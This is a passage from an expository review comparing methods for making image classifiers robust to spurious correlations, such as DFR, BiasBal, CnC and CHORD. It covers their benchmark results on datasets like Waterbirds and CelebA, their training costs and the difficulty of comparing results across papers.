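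Last-layer retraining leaves the encoder as ERM trained it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced DFR in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). DFR fits a new final layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of images from each group, which requires attribute labels for that set. AFR (automatic feature reweighting) avoids these labels by giving more weight to held-out images for which the ERM network assigns the correct class a low probability.

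BiasBal, from Hong and Yang, corrects the classifier's scores for the correlation between class and attribute. Let $\eta_y$ be the network's score for class $y$, and let $p(y\mid b)$ be the share of training images with attribute value $b$ that belong to class $y$. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\eta_y+\log p(y\mid b)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\eta_{y'}+\log p(y'\mid b)\big)}.$$

The correction comes from Bayes' rule, which makes $p(y\mid x,b)$ proportional to $p(x\mid y,b)\,p(y\mid b)$. If the images within each group look the same in training and in use, only the second factor changes when the correlation disappears. Training adds this factor to the scores, and the finished classifier leaves it out, so classifying a new image requires no attribute label.

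In the cow example with a 90% correlation, a network that has learned nothing has an ordinary loss of 0.69, and learning the ground lowers it to 0.33. Under BiasBal, the loss is already 0.33 when all the scores are equal, so learning the ground alone doesn't lower it. The network has to use the animal to do better.

### With attribute labels

The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for methods that use attribute labels for both training and validation. The first two rows are from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Asaad and colleagues, who took their baselines from an earlier benchmark. The number after each ± is the spread between runs.

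| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA, blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| CnC with true attribute labels | 90.1 ± 0.2 | 89.2 ± 1.0 |
| Group DRO | 89.9 ± 0.6 | 88.9 ± 1.3 |
| Group DRO, benchmark run | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 89.0 ± 0.7 |
| Resampling | 77.7 ± 1.2 | 87.4 ± 0.8 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 ± 0.7 | 89.7 ± 0.2 |
| DFR | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 90.4 ± 0.1 |
| GERNE | 90.2 ± 0.2 | 92.0 ± 0.2 |

CnC's lead over group DRO is 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.3 on CelebA, which is within the spread of group DRO's runs. Zhang and colleagues report an average lead of 0.9 points, but most of it comes from Colored MNIST, where CnC scored 80.6% (with a spread of 2.8 points) and group DRO 78.5% (with a spread of 4.5). Reweighting was about as good as CnC on CelebA, and DFR did slightly better than CnC on Waterbirds and CelebA without changing the encoder. These results give little reason to prefer CnC when attribute labels are available.

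The evidence that BiasCon does better than simpler remedies is stronger, at least when the correlation is extreme. The next table gives unbiased accuracy (%) from Hong and Yang, who ran all the methods themselves. "Separate layers" means training one final layer for each attribute value and combining their outputs.

| Task | Ordinary training | Separate layers | BiasBal | BiasCon | BiasCon and BiasBal |
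|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST, 99.9% correlation | 11.8 | 15.7 | 76.8 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Biased MNIST, 99% correlation | 90.8 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 79.0 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA, heavy makeup | 76.0 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 78.6 |
| UTKFace, gender; race | 87.4 | 88.9 | 90.4 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| UTKFace, gender; age | 72.3 | 75.6 | 78.8 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

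At 99.9% correlation, BiasCon was 18 points ahead of BiasBal, probably because BiasBal leaves very little to learn from typical images. A digit in its usual colour starts with a loss of about 0.001, so the 60 or so exceptions initially contribute about as much to the gradient as the other 59,940 images together. BiasCon still led without oversampling or extra image alterations, although Barbano and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result.

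On the face datasets, BiasBal matched or beat BiasCon in three of the four tasks. The largest difference was on UTKFace with age as the attribute, where BiasBal led by 15 points on bias-conflicting images.

Combining the contrastive loss with BiasBal gave the highest unbiased accuracy in nine of the ten settings that Hong and Yang tried, though often by less than a percentage point. The two are easy to combine because the contrastive loss acts on the embeddings and BiasBal acts on the scores. But the combination can raise accuracy on common groups while lowering it on rare ones. On the UTKFace age task, it reached 71.7% on bias-conflicting images, 5 points below BiasBal alone.

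Plain resampling also compares well with FairKL, Barbano and colleagues' loss term for matching distances. Asaad and colleagues report that, with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, resampling reached 45.1% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 69.8% on BFFHQ, compared with 33.3% and 64.8% for FairKL. Both methods used attribute labels, and the two papers' ERM figures are almost identical. GERNE raised the BFFHQ result to 77.1% by making the rare groups more common than the others.

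The comparison is still uncertain, because Asaad and colleagues copied the ERM figures from another paper but trained the resampled networks with their own settings, including a penalty on large weights. Such settings can greatly affect accuracy. With 1% bias-conflicting images, their resampling reached 50.1% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, while resampling in the disentangled feature augmentation paper reached 33.1% with half of each batch bias-conflicting. Part of the difference may be because Asaad and colleagues balanced all ten kinds of corruption, which makes 90% of each batch bias-conflicting.

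### Without attribute labels

When CnC appeared in 2022, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA among methods that train without attribute labels. The next table compares it with other methods, using results from *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each entry gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent. ShortcutProbe and Evidential Alignment are two other recent methods that infer a network's shortcuts without attribute labels.

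| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA, blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 / 97.3 | 47.2 / 95.6 |
| JTT | 86.7 / 93.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 |
| CnC | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 |
| AFR | 90.4 / 94.2 | 82.0 / 91.3 |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8 / 95.0 | 83.4 / 91.4 |
| NSF | 91.1 / 95.7 | 84.3 / 88.7 |
| Evidential Alignment | 92.2 / 95.1 | 84.4 / 92.3 |
| CHORD | 93.1 / 95.5 | 89.1 / 90.8 |
| DFR, with attribute labels in validation | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 |

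CnC is no longer near the top on Waterbirds, where it trails AFR by 1.9 points and CHORD by 4.6. On CelebA, it beats AFR by 6.8 points and trails CHORD by only 0.3.

NSF (Neutralizing Spurious Features) and CHORD both build on a frozen ERM encoder. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, introduced NSF, which works in four steps:

1. It averages the embeddings of each class and marks an image as an outlier if it lies closer to another class's average than to its own. If the network relies on the background, many waterbirds on land should be outliers.
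2. For each class, it calculates the average embedding of the outliers and that of the other images, then takes the midpoint. This estimates where the class would be centred if the two sets were equally large.
3. It learns one scaling factor for each number in the embedding, so that images move towards their class's midpoint. Numbers that mainly reflect the background should shrink.
4. It trains a new final layer on batches that are half outliers and half other images, keeping only the outliers that the scaling has moved back to their own class.

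CHORD also takes sets of outliers from other pretrained encoders, and on CelebA it used six, including CLIP and DINO. It counts an outlier from another encoder only if the image is also an outlier for the ERM network and the scaling moves it back to its class. Worst-group accuracy was 84.3% with the ERM network's outliers alone and 89.1% with the other encoders' outliers added. When Li and colleagues replaced the six encoders' outliers with random images, accuracy fell to 75.3%, so the choice of images matters, not just their number.

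### Is the final layer the real problem?

The strong results of DFR, AFR and CHORD support a different explanation for spurious reliance from the one behind contrastive losses. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ERM already learns the features that define the class, even when the classifier relies on the background. They attribute this reliance to the final layer, which gives the background too much weight, and correct it by retraining that layer.

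Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested the idea more broadly in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). They took encoders trained with either ERM or a specialised method such as group DRO, then retrained the final layer of each on held-out data without the correlation. ERM's features were highly competitive with the others. The network's architecture and pretraining strongly affected the quality of its features.

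Zhang and colleagues' own measurements fit this view. The embeddings from their ERM, JTT and CnC networks contained similar amounts of information about the class and differed mainly in how much they contained about the attribute. In an experiment with NSF on Waterbirds, scaling the frozen embeddings raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 87.9%, and training the final layer on balanced batches without the scaling raised it to 86.9%.

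The reason to change the encoder is that a new final layer can relearn the shortcut if the embeddings still contain it. DFR avoids this by using balanced data, which may not be available. Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder with CnC's contrastive loss alone, then froze it and fitted the final layer with ordinary cross-entropy. The resulting classifier relied much less on the background than one trained with ERM. But when cross-entropy also updated the encoder, it largely undid the contrastive training, and the gap between worst-group and average accuracy became about as large as with ERM.

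Results on CelebA also give some support for changing the encoder. AFR's worst-group accuracy was well below CnC's, and Le and colleagues did much better with their full method than by retraining only the final layer. But CHORD reached 89.1% with a frozen ERM encoder, so the frozen embeddings must contain enough information about hair colour, and the hard part is finding the right images for retraining.

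The argument for last-layer retraining is weaker when ERM hasn't learned the class well. The encoders in the Waterbirds and CelebA comparisons start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which already respond to many properties of birds and faces. On Colored MNIST, where the network starts from random weights, ERM's embeddings contained less information about the digit as the spurious correlation strengthened. A new final layer can't recover information that the encoder has discarded. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation of CHORD.

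### Training cost

Retraining a final layer takes seconds once the embeddings are available. On one GeForce 3090 graphics card, NSF took about 2 seconds on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA, while CHORD took 4.5 and 13.9. These times exclude training the ERM network and computing the embeddings, which for CHORD includes running every image through the additional encoders. Li and colleagues, citing the AFR paper, write that JTT and CnC take minutes to hours.

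CnC also starts with an ERM network, so its extra computation is the second round of training. With the batches in its published algorithm, CnC would process up to about 310,000 images per epoch on Waterbirds, roughly 65 times as many as ordinary training.

BiasCon needs less compute because it trains only one network. That network processes about three times as many images per step as in ordinary training, because of the second batch and the altered copies. BiasBal only adds a fixed number to each score, which takes almost no extra compute. Hong and Yang don't report training times for either method.

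The difference grows when a user has to try many settings, because testing another value of CnC's temperature or loss weight means training the encoder again, while AFR and DFR can reuse the same embeddings.

### Why the comparisons are hard to trust

Published results for the same method can differ by more than the gap between methods. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 78.6% in Asaad and colleagues' table, 89.9% in Zhang and colleagues' table, and 91.4% in both papers by Li and colleagues. JTT's is 83.8% in Zhang and colleagues' runs and 86.7% in later tables. CnC's lead over JTT on Waterbirds is therefore 4.7 points or 1.8 points, depending on which JTT figure is used.

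All three later papers give exactly the 2022 results for CnC, so they apparently copied them. Copying saves computation and avoids weak reruns, but it means comparing methods that started from different networks. The ERM network in the CnC experiments had a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% on Waterbirds, whereas the one in the papers on NSF and CHORD reached 72.6%. To be generous to competing methods, Li and colleagues reported the better of the published result and their own rerun.

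CHORD also had advantages that CnC lacked. It used the additional encoders, and it fitted its scaling and final layer on the validation images, although without attribute labels. On Waterbirds, those images lack the spurious correlation, so CHORD's final layer was trained on much better data than CnC's. CelebA's validation images keep the correlation, so the comparison there is fairer, and the two methods are nearly equal. CHORD's 89.1% is an average over ten final layers trained on a single ERM encoder. With three separately trained encoders, its average was 88.6%, slightly below CnC's 88.8%.

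The papers disagree about which methods used attribute labels for validation. Li and colleagues' 2025 table lists JTT, CnC and AFR as using none. Their 2026 table corrects this for JTT and AFR but not for CnC, which Zhang and colleagues list among the methods that need these labels for tuning.

The next table, from Asaad and colleagues, shows how much these labels can affect worst-group accuracy (%). It gives results for DFR and GERNE with different amounts of attribute information.

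| Attribute labels available | DFR, Waterbirds | GERNE, Waterbirds | DFR, CelebA | GERNE, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 91.0 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 92.0 |
| Validation only | 89.0 | 90.2 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Neither | 89.0 | 89.9 | 73.7 | 74.2 |

Removing the attribute labels from the validation set lowered accuracy on CelebA by about 12 points but made almost no difference on Waterbirds. Without these labels, the benchmark chooses settings by accuracy on the worst class. Nearly all blond people in CelebA's validation set are women, so this measure barely reflects accuracy on blond men. CnC's 88.8% belongs in the "validation only" row, where it beats both methods. The last row has no CnC result, so a user without any attribute labels can't expect to reach 88.8%.

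Tuning can also determine which method ranks first. On Colored MNIST, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ of CnC's contrastive loss and got a worst-group accuracy of 70.4% at 0.2, 74.2% at 0.4, 75.3% at 0.6, 77.4% at 0.8 and 75.8% at 0.9. The best competing method was GEORGE, which clusters an ERM network's embeddings and runs group DRO on the clusters. It reached 76.4%, so CnC beat it only at $\lambda = 0.8$.
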